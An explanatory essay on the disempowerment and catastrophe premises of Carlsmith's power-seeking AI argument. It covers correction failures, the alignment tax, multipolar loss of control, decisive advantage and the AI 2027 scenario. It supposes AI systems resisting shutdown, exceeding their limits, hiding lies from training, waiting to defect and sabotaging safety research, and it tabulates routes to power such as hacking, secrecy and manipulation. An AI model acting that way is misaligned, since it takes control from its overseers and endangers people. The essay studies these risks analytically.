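# From high-impact AI power-seeking to permanent human disempowerment

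## The last two steps of the argument and what they claim

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or does comparably severe, lasting damage to humanity's prospects. In one of the most prominent accounts of how this might happen, people build AI agents whose goals are wrong in some way, and the agents gather money, computing power and influence because these help with almost any goal. People try to stop them and fail, and humans permanently lose control of the world.

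Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy (a large funder of work on AI risk), turned this account into an argument with six numbered premises and gave each a rough probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tries to rebut the argument but still treats Carlsmith's six premises as a leading formulation of it.

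The premises draw on a comparison with chimpanzees. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and many people attribute this to human intelligence, so perhaps humans should think hard before building something smarter than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control a good deal about how they train an AI. He thinks some worry remains despite these objections, because AI agents differ from ordinary dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent would actively work against the people trying to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are.

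### The six premises

All six are about what happens by 2070. The probabilities are degrees of belief, and Carlsmith warns readers to treat them as very tentative.

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence in 2021, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS systems": advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
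| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High impact: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
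| 6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith would raise by a percentage point or two to include power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He reports that his central estimate in 2021 moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high guesses for the individual premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

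Each credence after the first assumes that everything above it in the table is true. The 40% on premise 5 is therefore Carlsmith's probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity if people have already built these systems, deployed misaligned ones and lost a trillion dollars to them, not his overall probability of disempowerment. Someone who shared all his numbers and then learned that the first four premises were true should raise their probability for the full argument from 5% to 38% (40% times 95%), and nearly all their remaining doubt would be about premise 5.

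Carlsmith lists ways to get this kind of conditioning wrong. One is failing to imagine what you would believe if the earlier premises had come true. Carlsmith expects a number of early, correctable failures before any very costly one, so for premise 4 to be true, people must have seen those failures and not responded well enough. A reader who reaches premise 5 and thinks "surely people would react" needs to remember that, by assumption, people already reacted once and it wasn't enough. But a trillion-dollar loss would be a much stronger warning than the earlier failures. Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the premises as free-standing claims. That is fine for criticising them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities together would then be valid only if the premises were independent, which they clearly aren't.

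The trillion-dollar threshold is a bit odd. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, but he also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone some $16 trillion, and humans remained in charge after that. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's work in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, didn't know what to picture at premise 4. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows growth or the collapse of one very valuable company, and some of these would be much more worrying signs of what might follow than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate the probability of disempowerment directly.

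Carlsmith agreed that there was some ambiguity and added a case that adds to it. AI systems might outgrow human institutions, with a thriving economy of their own and a head start into space, without causing any "damage". Premise 4 would then be false even though humans had been marginalized. In a shorter version of his argument, he merges the last three premises into one and gives it a credence of 20%.

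### What the terms mean

An APS system has advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it isn't strategically aware. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner if it isn't choosing its words to further some objective.

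"Today's world" here means the world of 2021. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he deliberately used that year as the standard, to allow for a future in which everyone has much better defences and APS systems don't get very far. The definition doesn't guarantee that such a system could take over anything. It also allows a "system" to consist of many smaller ones working together, which bothered Garfinkel. He thought that if an automated company with thousands of parts seeks power, human institutions may be a better guide to it than human psychology. Carlsmith wasn't sure how much this mattered, but acknowledged that his abstractions could mislead here.

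Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers didn't intend and that comes from a problem with the AI's objectives. This excludes mere incompetence, such as when an AI trying to make its owner money on the stock market loses it by misjudging a share.

Most misaligned behaviour isn't power-seeking, as his example of an AI running an electrical grid for two towns shows. A flaw in the AI's objectives leads it, in certain storms, to send electricity only to the first town. People in the second town may suffer badly, but the AI is using only the power it already has. Its behaviour would become misaligned power-seeking if it broke into other computers to get more processing capacity for the job, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from control of the grid.

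*Correction* means noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. This would sometimes be easy, as when a lab sees that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if an AI had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Premise 5 is somewhat stronger than the claim that correction fails. Carlsmith considers cases where people can't remove a misaligned system, or won't accept what removing it would require (shutting down the internet, for example), and end up sharing power with it. In such cases correction has failed, but humans still hold some power. He thinks the situation would still be dire, and he questions how long it could last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

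Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe loosely follows that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilization could realistically develop. The word "realistically" matters because an AI that had taken over could in principle hand everything back and build a paradise, just as a totalitarian regime could in principle reform itself tomorrow. If bare possibility were enough, takeover by such an AI would destroy no potential. But putting probabilities into the definition causes another problem, because learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could then count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves this problem open.

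On this definition, a catastrophe doesn't require extinction. A world without humans in charge isn't automatically a catastrophe either, because Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity", which is why the argument needs a sixth premise.

### The qualifiers in premise 5

"In aggregate" means that no single AI has to conquer the world. Earlier writing on AI risk often assumed that one would, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario. Carlsmith also counts multipolar scenarios, in which many systems of similar strength compete and make deals with each other while humans lose out. No one person or government rules the world, and people fight among themselves all the time, but chimpanzees still have no say. Arguing that no AI could ever beat all the others therefore doesn't refute the premise unless it follows that humans keep a share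 of the power.

"Permanently" excludes disasters from which people recover. If AI systems ran the world for ten years and a human uprising then shut them down, premise 5 would be false, however many people had died in the meantime. To stay safe after recovering, Carlsmith notes, people would have to correct the problem and also prevent it from arising again. He thinks this probably means dealing with at least one of its causes: the difficulty of making these systems safe, the strong incentives to use them anyway, or the large number of people in a position to take the risk.

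Carlsmith uses the "~" in "~all of humanity" to mean "nearly". The premise would still be true if a handful of human collaborators had some influence over their AI rulers, but presumably not if a large part of the world were under lasting human control. He also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. If a dictator seized the planet with a perfectly obedient AI army, nearly everyone would be powerless, but this wouldn't count because the AI would be doing what its user intended.

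Carlsmith also requires the loss of power to be unintentional, though he states this condition elsewhere in his report and not in the premise itself. He doesn't assume that humans should keep power forever. Sharing it with AI systems might turn out to be the right thing, especially if some of them are conscious. He is concerned about AI agents that force this on people before anyone has understood the choice.

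### Which outcomes count as disempowerment

Garfinkel thought Carlsmith's report much clearer than almost everything else written on the subject. He most wanted further clarification of "disempowerment", the outcome the report tries to predict. He wrote that some outcomes obviously qualified, such as the killing of all humans, or a purely AI-run government that imprisons or persecutes them. He couldn't tell whether these were the typical cases, or what else counted. Carlsmith replied that they were close to the typical cases. He also counted futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, above all on the cosmic scale that he thinks would otherwise have been open to them.

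Garfinkel's test case was *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a world dominated by "ems", which are human brains copied into software. Garfinkel asked whether humanity would have permanently lost its power by accident if the ems were instead AI systems trained to imitate people very closely, and could see a case for either answer.

Carlsmith answered that it depends first on whether ems are human. He is inclined to say that literal copies of human brains are, in the sense that matters for whether human values still determine what happens. If they aren't, it also depends on how intentional the change was. Ems might have become dominant through a long series of voluntary trades that each left both sides better off, even though most people, on reflection, wouldn't have wanted the result. Carlsmith called this an edge case for his definition that could well matter in practice.

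He then offered a general measure, "resource-weighted influence" over the future. If things go wrong with AI, humans will have very little of it compared with what would have been possible. It is roughly the share of all resources ever used that are used according to human decisions. People could be numerous, healthy and free in their daily lives and still have almost none of this influence.

This helps, but it doesn't fit perfectly with another of Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel had described an AI like a benign dictator, which behaves as if it cares about human welfare and inequality and leaves people about as much personal freedom as they have now, but won't let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans are still free to direct "tons of resources" as they like. That standard is absolute, whereas resource-weighted influence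 is relative to what humans might have had. The two measures agree on a small scale but diverge once space is included, because a humanity that kept the whole Earth and nothing else would direct enormous resources by present standards, but only a tiny share of the galaxy's.

Garfinkel also asked whether to imagine a sudden loss of human control or a gradual one, in which different sets of AI systems each remove a little from year to year. Carlsmith gave most weight to two scenarios. In the first, some group of AI systems gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. In the second, misaligned systems all over the world gain power without coordinating, within a fairly short period, perhaps under five years. He thought slower versions were possible too, but was more hopeful that people would notice and organise to stop them.

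The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives a more systematic treatment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a 2024 working paper that later appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. He starts from an old distinction between *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to*, the ability to do things. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, while her patients can also do more than before. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which Bales points out is power-to. So "AI systems will become very powerful" doesn't by itself imply "humans will lose their power". The argument needs another premise, for instance that the systems take resources people need or use their new abilities to control people.

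Bales then separates three things that "disempowerment" could mean.

- **Domination** is being under someone else's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the players, who agree to it and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't dominate them. AI systems that forced people to work for them, for the systems' own ends, would.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a decent life: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things that feel meaningful. It can happen without anyone giving orders. If AI systems took nearly all the land, energy and raw materials for projects of their own, people might be unable to feed themselves even though no system had any interest in controlling them.
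- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. In Bales's example humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilization in which humans have no say.

The galaxy example is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and Bales isn't sure it should be called "disempowerment", since people in it could still have a flourishing society. He suspects that what to call it is hard to separate from how bad it is. He also thinks large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement become much more likely if some AI systems have goals that are very broad in time and scale. For example, control of civilization might be very useful to a trading program that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, but it is of little use to one that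 only has to advise on one share in the next minute.

In Bales's terms, Carlsmith's typical cases involve at least one of the first two kinds of loss as well as the third, while his measure of resource-weighted influence is about disenfranchisement alone. Which meaning of disempowerment we choose affects the last two premises in opposite ways. If disenfranchisement is enough, more futures count as disempowerment, so premise 5 is easier to believe. But in some of those futures billions of people live well on Earth, so it takes more argument to show that all of them would be existential catastrophes, as premise 6 claims. If the word is kept for extinction, imprisonment and destitution, premise 6 seems easier to defend, but premise 5 is much harder to establish. Carlsmith's 40% and 95% only make sense together if both use the same meaning.

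Someone who accepts the first four premises still has to decide whether the damage would spread until nearly everyone had permanently lost power, and how bad that would be.

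## The view that many misaligned systems together would leave humans without power

Carlsmith argues for premise 5 by considering a world in which nearly all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways, and these systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. He thinks humans in that world would be in a "tenuous" position, even if the systems were also competing with each other.

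The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Some writers on AI risk focus on dramatic versions of "take-off", the transition to much more powerful and dangerous AI. It might happen very quickly, or much faster than past trends would suggest. It might leave one group far ahead of everyone else. AI systems might cause it by speeding up AI research, or one system might cause it by repeatedly improving itself. Carlsmith treats these as separate possibilities, since take-off could be fast and still leave no one far ahead, and he assumes none of them. A fast take-off would make things worse, partly by giving people less time to learn from failures, but he thinks the risk is serious without it.

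In his comparison, chimpanzees have no say even though no single human rules the world. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he adds that humans became the dominant species without any group of them coordinating to take over, and that AI systems could do the same much faster.

The comparison shows that rivalry among the powerful needn't help the powerless, but it is much weaker evidence that humans would become powerless in the first place. Chimpanzees have never had a group of humans under their command, whereas people would start out owning nearly everything, and some of their AI systems might obey them. If a fair share of the most capable systems were obedient, humans would have strong allies in the competition and the comparison would no longer fit. The comparison therefore depends on the first condition and doesn't support it.

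The second condition matters because growth alone can shift power a long way. In an invented example, misaligned systems control a tenth of the world's resources and increase them by 30% a year, while humans' resources grow by 3% a year. The systems would control just over half of all resources after ten years and 92% after twenty, without having taken anything from anyone. By then humans would be about 80% richer but would have lost most of what Carlsmith calls resource-weighted influence. The loss would not yet be permanent, because they might still be able to tax, seize or switch off what the systems had built. This is why he writes "drive and control". If AI systems did most of the work but people still owned the results and decided what to do with them, the second condition would not be met.

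### From seeking power to having it

In Carlsmith's account, whether a system seeking power gets it depends on the system's own abilities and the strength of the opposition. By the time APS systems exist, people will probably have much better ways of detecting and stopping bad behaviour than they had in 2021, including some that use AI. A misaligned system may also have to contend with other misaligned systems with different goals. A system can be better than any human at several important tasks without being able to do everything physically possible.

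He lists eleven factors that would affect how far a system gets.

| Factor | What it would add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | Skills that the system lacks, or more of those it has | Needs computing power, data and real-world trial and error; outperforming the best individuals isn't the same as outperforming the best organisations |
| Secrecy | Time before anyone reacts | Governments, banks and labs monitor activity; research and manufacturing are hard to hide |
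| Hacking | Access to other people's computers, money, information and machinery | Has to beat the defences of its own time, which may have improved a lot |
| Computing power | More copies, faster copies and the means to train new systems | Others want it too, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Money | A way to buy many of the other things in this table | A poor starting position, competitors and legal constraints |
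| Automated infrastructure | Factories, labs, vehicles and weapons that run without people | Depends on how much automation there is by then |
| Human labour | People to do what machines can't, in return for pay or promises, or because of persuasion or threats | Needs people to go along with it, and any of them could report it |
| Social influence | More favourable laws and politics, and weaker human institutions | Many others are trying to influence the same people |
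| New technology | Better chips, manufacturing and weapons | Takes time, laboratories, workers and experiments |
| Coordination | Copies may share information and act together better than human groups do | Systems with different goals have to divide whatever they win |
| Destructive capacity | The ability to threaten or kill people, or to ruin the conditions they need to live | Training may have removed the willingness to harm people directly; existing infrastructure suits humans |

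Carlsmith doesn't spell out the limits on human labour and social influence, and he raised the limit on coordination only later, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He also points out that a system could get much of its power by selling useful goods and services rather than by force.

Most of these limits mainly constrain a system that starts with very little. An AI that has escaped from a lab must find computers, money and willing people before anyone notices. An AI that already manages a company's factories has all of these, and nobody finds its activity suspicious. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith places the possible scenarios on a spectrum by how much power people voluntarily hand over before any AI misbehaves. At one end, a system in a high-security test environment escapes and takes over the world. At the other, AI systems are already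 running the companies, governments, courts and armies when they start to disobey. His second condition puts the world near this second end, where few of the limits in the table would help much.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment, also about chimpanzees, to explain why people would give so much power to systems they had good reason to distrust, even after a trillion dollars of damage. Scientists have engineered chimps that are much more intelligent than humans. In return for food and entertainment, these chimps will design vaccines, plan military campaigns and work out how to win elections, but they would seize power in some circumstances. Carlsmith thinks some people would find the offer too good to refuse, particularly in a pandemic. Anyone who refused would lose elections and fall behind business and military rivals. This explains why people would use the systems for a great deal of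 work, but it doesn't show that they would give up the ability to take the work back, which is what "control" requires.

### How correction could fail

Carlsmith thinks that correction may well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He can imagine AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, with humans containing each incident. A frightening incident might lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, sign treaties or even ban some kinds of automation worldwide, steps they wouldn't have considered before. He finds some hope in history. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, nuclear weapons have spread less and been used less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have chosen not to clone humans. But unlike these technologies, a misaligned APS system might resist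 restrictions.

People may correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objectives. Suppose developers catch an AI lying and train it by penalising every lie they find. Instead of learning not to lie, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training gives it information about which lies those are. The developers would then see fewer lies whether or not the AI had become honest, which is one reason Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on early warnings.

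A misaligned system might also behave well for years after people start using it. If an open attempt to gain power would probably fail, a system with long-term goals would do better to keep working and wait. Its incentives could change later, for example if other misaligned systems caused so much disruption that governments could no longer respond effectively. People would then face many failures at once, some in systems with long and excellent records. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 could itself be this kind of disruption, so it might make premise 5 more likely as well as serve as a warning.

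Aligned systems may also cost more or be less capable than riskier ones, a disadvantage called the *alignment tax*. If a safe AI for defending computer networks costs twice as much to run as a risky one of the same quality, a company that chooses the safe one gets half as much defence for the same budget. The tax would therefore hinder people who try to correct the problem by using aligned systems to fight misaligned ones.

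The tax also affects who has the strongest AI. Developers who spend less on safety can spend more on capability, so careful developers must either fall behind or lower their own standards. Carlsmith notes that the more responsible developers may also have more money and talent, which would help them compete. He also notes that drug companies haven't abandoned safety despite strong reasons to be first to market, perhaps because of market pressure, regulation and legal liability. Whether AI developers would behave more like drug companies or more like greenhouse gas emitters is an empirical question.

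The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be careful. If each of twenty developers had a 95% chance of being careful enough, and these chances were independent, the chance that all twenty were careful would be only 36%. In reality the chances are linked, because if alignment is easy, it will be easy for everyone. But even if somebody is nearly certain to be careless, that isn't enough to satisfy Carlsmith's first condition, which is about nearly *all* of the most capable systems. The careless developers must also be ahead, or the careful ones must be failing without knowing it. Carlsmith's main reason to expect careless developers to be ahead is the alignment tax, while superficial fixes could hide the careful developers' failures from them.

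Carlsmith gives premise 5 a 40% probability. Losing a trillion dollars is very different from losing control of the world, and he doesn't think the first must lead to the second, especially if capabilities improve gradually. But he thinks things would already look dire by the time losses reached a trillion dollars.

### If safe systems can compete

The first condition mostly depends on there being no alignment method that is both reliable and competitive. When he states it, Carlsmith's example of why nearly all of the most capable systems might be misaligned is that people lack alignment methods that are competitive and keep working as capabilities increase. The argument from the alignment tax also depends on the lack of such a method. The risk from careless developers doesn't, since they might ignore a safe method even if it put them at no disadvantage. Nor does the risk from systems deployed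 before the method existed, which might still be waiting for a better opportunity.

Someone who has reached premise 5 has already granted premise 3, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, so it would be odd for them to assume that a cheap alignment method was available all along. But premise 3 doesn't rule out finding one after the damage. A trillion-dollar loss would presumably lead to much more spending on safety research. Governments could also use fines and liability to make the riskier systems more expensive, so that safe systems could compete without getting any cheaper to build.

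Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two standards. "Fully competitive safety" means careful developers could keep pace with extremely incautious ones up to the most powerful AI anyone could build. "Adequately competitive safety" means only that the alignment tax is low enough to avoid a loss of control, given who is actually competing. He thinks the second is sufficient. Nearly all developers have some interest in keeping control of their own systems, so even incautious ones might use a safe method if someone shared it with them.

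Nobody knows how large the tax will be. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another essay in the same series, Carlsmith treats its size as partly a fact about the technology that people have to discover. For example, developers may have to give up some capability to keep AI agents reasoning in a form that humans can read, and it isn't clear how much.

Some researchers have become more optimistic about alignment in general. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another researcher, left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. The article disagrees with them. If these researchers are right,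 both the first condition and premise 3 are doubtful, so their optimism is less relevant to someone who has granted premise 3 for the sake of argument.

Carlsmith warns that even if a good method does arrive, humans could still lose control soon afterwards. A misaligned AI might already be loose, the people with the method might have too little power compared with the reckless ones, or the method might stop working as the race continued. But misaligned systems would now face aligned systems of similar ability. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he writes that the aligned systems could fix security flaws in the world's software, watch for misbehaving AI, detect attempts to manipulate people and help to develop defences against biological weapons. By competing in the ordinary economy, they would also leave less money and influence for misaligned systems to gain, although he doubts that this is the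 best use of safety efforts.

This would make the case for premise 5 much weaker. Aligned systems would be producing a good part of the world's growth, so the second condition might fail along with the first. A minority of misaligned systems could still win if attack were much easier than defence, or if obeying human rules slowed the aligned systems down too much. Those are real possibilities, but the chimpanzee comparison doesn't support them, so they need separate arguments.

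In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental problem with artificial superintelligence is that it would give people great power and easier access to dangerous technologies, even if alignment worked. He thinks that much alignment work makes this worse by speeding up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, easy alignment would make the world less safe than it appears. But premise 5 excludes disasters in which obedient AI helps people do terrible things.

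The harm from an alignment tax also depends on whether everyone insists on racing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote after joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith considers two countries that could each build superintelligence. One thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, this country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

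The example makes the tax look less dangerous than it did in 2021, since careful countries could accept it together. But it assumes that both sides believe in the risk. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country that didn't would rush regardless of what its rival did, and might not want an agreement. A single careful developer can't do much about this. It can slow down until it has used up its lead, or drop out and leave the race to developers who may be less careful.

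### What the argument has to explain now

Carlsmith's newer essays keep the 2021 report's central claim that many AI systems could end up with all the power without coordinating. He now prefers "loss of control" to "AI takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort.

However, Carlsmith also concedes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* that he had been too vague about why systems would seek power at all. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. This gives an AI some reason to seek power, but it still has to compare its best plan for doing so with its best alternative. It might prefer the alternative because it objects to the lying or violence the plan requires, expects to fail, or is fairly satisfied with the work it already has.

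These considerations matter less for an AI that could easily take over in many different ways, because it needn't fear failure and can probably find a method it doesn't object to. In a world of many evenly matched systems, each may be much less sure of success, so it is harder to show that nearly all of them would try. Granting premise 4 doesn't solve this problem, because a few systems could have caused all the damage while the rest had no interest in joining them.

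Carlsmith adds that the argument for an uncoordinated loss of control must also explain why all the relevant systems are misaligned (a story about one dominant AI needs only one) and why they all disobey at around the same time. If one company's best AI goes rogue, people can ask another company's AI to help stop it, unless that one goes rogue as well. If the two went rogue several years apart, people would have time to correct the first failure before dealing with the second.

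He has partial answers to both. Different companies train their systems with similar techniques, so the systems may share the same flaws. A war or natural disaster could make power easier to seize and change the incentives of many systems at once. One system's attempt to seize power could have the same effect, because others might want a share of the gains or fear that its defeat would leave them worse off. These are plausible ways for many systems to fail together, but he doesn't say how likely they are, and the condition they need to explain is demanding.

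The 2025 essay also gives a reason for more concern. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent one AI from dominating everyone else, but only because other powerful AI systems would hold it back. Humans would then depend on those other systems, and would lose this protection if they joined the first one or stopped working for people. He expects that, by default, superintelligent agents would leave humanity relying either on active efforts to restrict them or on their choosing not to seek power.

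*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a 2025 article by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the correlation more simply. Once an AI can do roughly human-level work, companies might run hundreds of millions of copies of it. If the original secretly wanted power, every copy would too. The copies could earn money, do research and become essential to the economy, and then wait until they had an overwhelming advantage. Their shared goals make it much easier to see why so many systems would be misaligned and why they might act together, but also bring the argument closer to the story of a single dominant AI that Carlsmith wanted to do without. The article's other two routes are one superintelligent system and a group of different systems that unite against humanity. It doesn't include Carlsmith's case of systems that leave humans powerless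 without ever cooperating.

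## The view that one system could gain a decisive advantage quickly

Premise 5 would be much easier to defend if one AI could become far stronger than everything else, because it wouldn't matter whether other systems failed too. A defender would still have to explain how one system could get so far ahead.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained his view in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The published version includes Carlsmith's replies and short summaries of Soares's answers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, later made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built by anyone with methods like today's will kill everyone.

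### Why Soares expects a short contest

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to dominate everyone else a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that makes a fortune on the stock market doesn't have one, because governments can still freeze its accounts and its owners can still switch it off. Soares mostly worries about an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. Such a system would win before regulators, armies or rival AIs could respond.

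He thinks the main obstacle to gaining such an advantage is the quality of the thinking, not money, factories or staff. With an internet connection, an AI could already earn money anonymously and hire people remotely to do physical work. He also thinks the laws of physics are "full of exploitable hacks", such as electricity and nuclear fission, which give enormous power to whoever understands them. A mind that understood nature much better than humans do might find more of these and work out most of the details by reasoning alone.

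Soares also expects ability to rise in jumps as thinking improves. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If he is right, AI systems might improve steadily for years but remain useless for some very hard task, then quickly become able to do it.

People trying to make the world safe would also have a harder job than an AI trying to take it over. They would need to stop every other AI from destroying the world, and leave something trustworthy in charge afterwards. An AI that didn't care about humans could choose from a much wider range of cruder plans.

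### Carlsmith's doubts about jumps

Soares argued that an AI that gets 90% of the way through designing a powerful new technology doesn't get 90% of the technology's effects. Carlsmith replied that almost-working versions are often useful. For example, the first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet in 1903, and it took time before they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Microsoft Word also improved gradually. Soares answered that having most of a design might let someone do many impressive things, but it wouldn't let them "90%-save the world".

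Both of them can be right. Aeroplanes in general improved gradually, but an aeroplane with 90% of the range needed to cross the Atlantic still can't cross it. However, by the time one aeroplane could make the crossing, many people were building others that were nearly as good, and anyone could see that a crossing would soon be possible. A threshold only gives someone a decisive lead if they can exploit it before others cross it too. It also matters whether the others have used systems just short of the threshold to build defences. Soares's example shows that thresholds exist, but not that one system would cross an important one alone.

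Carlsmith found the comparison between engineers and six-year-olds more convincing. He thought one ordinary step in scaling, to a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), might dramatically improve how well AI thinks. But he asked why AI would take over human mental work all at once. It might instead master minutes-long tasks well before months-long ones, and people would then spend years using and studying the weaker systems.

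Carlsmith also said that it is harder to explain how an AI could gain a decisive advantage if it lacks exotic technology and nearly unlimited hacking ability. The AI would then have to win through persuasion, ordinary economic success or control of existing weapons, and each of these gives people more chances to notice and resist. He conceded that the most dangerous methods may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

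Soares replied that unlimited hacking, advanced biological and molecular technology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics would easily be enough. They probably would be, but Carlsmith had asked what would happen without them. Soares considered the question more or less settled. He suspected the real disagreement might be about whether general intelligence differs so much from narrow skills that its arrival would be sudden and overwhelming.

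Yudkowsky often compares the situation to playing chess against a far stronger player. You can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the moves, so the lack of a convincing story about how an AI would win shouldn't reassure us. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to know the exact plan in advance, but chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to an ordinary club player, and an AI that has just escaped from a lab starts with far fewer resources than humanity. The comparison only works if better thinking can make up for that very large shortage, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether it can.

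Some of their disagreement may come from definitions. Soares discussed systems that can reason deeply enough to reach the truly dangerous technologies, while Carlsmith's APS systems only have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Soares acknowledged that this change of definition might be affecting his answers, which included 95% for the last step of Carlsmith's shorter argument. A reader could agree that the systems Soares has in mind would win easily and still doubt that the APS systems in premise 4 would be that strong.

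### A decisive advantage that people hand over

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a way for AI to gain the same advantage with much more human help. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Eli Lifland, another co-author, discusses the scenario and its weak points with Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

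In the scenario, AI agents at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, come close to automating all of its coding in early 2027. They speed up the research that produces their successors, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. China steals OpenBrain's model and remains only a few months behind. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the ending where it doesn't, the AI passes its own goals on to its successor, and people put the successor to work throughout the company and the government. During 2028 and 2029, robots build factories that make more robots. Humans still formally approve decisions but have little real power, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly all of them.

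Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. After that, the AI has little to fear from waiting until its industry can run without people, though two years is a long time for a superintelligence to wait. He admitted that it was slightly odd for the AI to be so confident of staying in control while doubting that it could survive alone, and said that he and his coauthors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. The timing makes little difference to premise 5, because by 2028 people have already lost the ability to change course.

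This story requires less exotic technology than Soares's, since people provide the computers, factories and authority. But people also have to keep trusting the system. In the story, they do so mostly because of the race with China, since a country that didn't hand its industry over to AI would fall far behind one that did. The scenario also doesn't include a costly public failure that people survive before they lose control. Its AI behaves well enough to gain almost everything first, so the scenario is little evidence about whether people would still hand over this power after a trillion-dollar disaster.

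The American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they agree to create a new system that serves both sets of goals, so there isn't strictly one winner either. Lifland said the new system was technically one AI but might act like two. He was unsure how much the number of AIs would matter, and suggested that a few actors might at some point gain the ability to decide the future between them. Any number of different AIs could exist later, but they would all result from what those actors decided.

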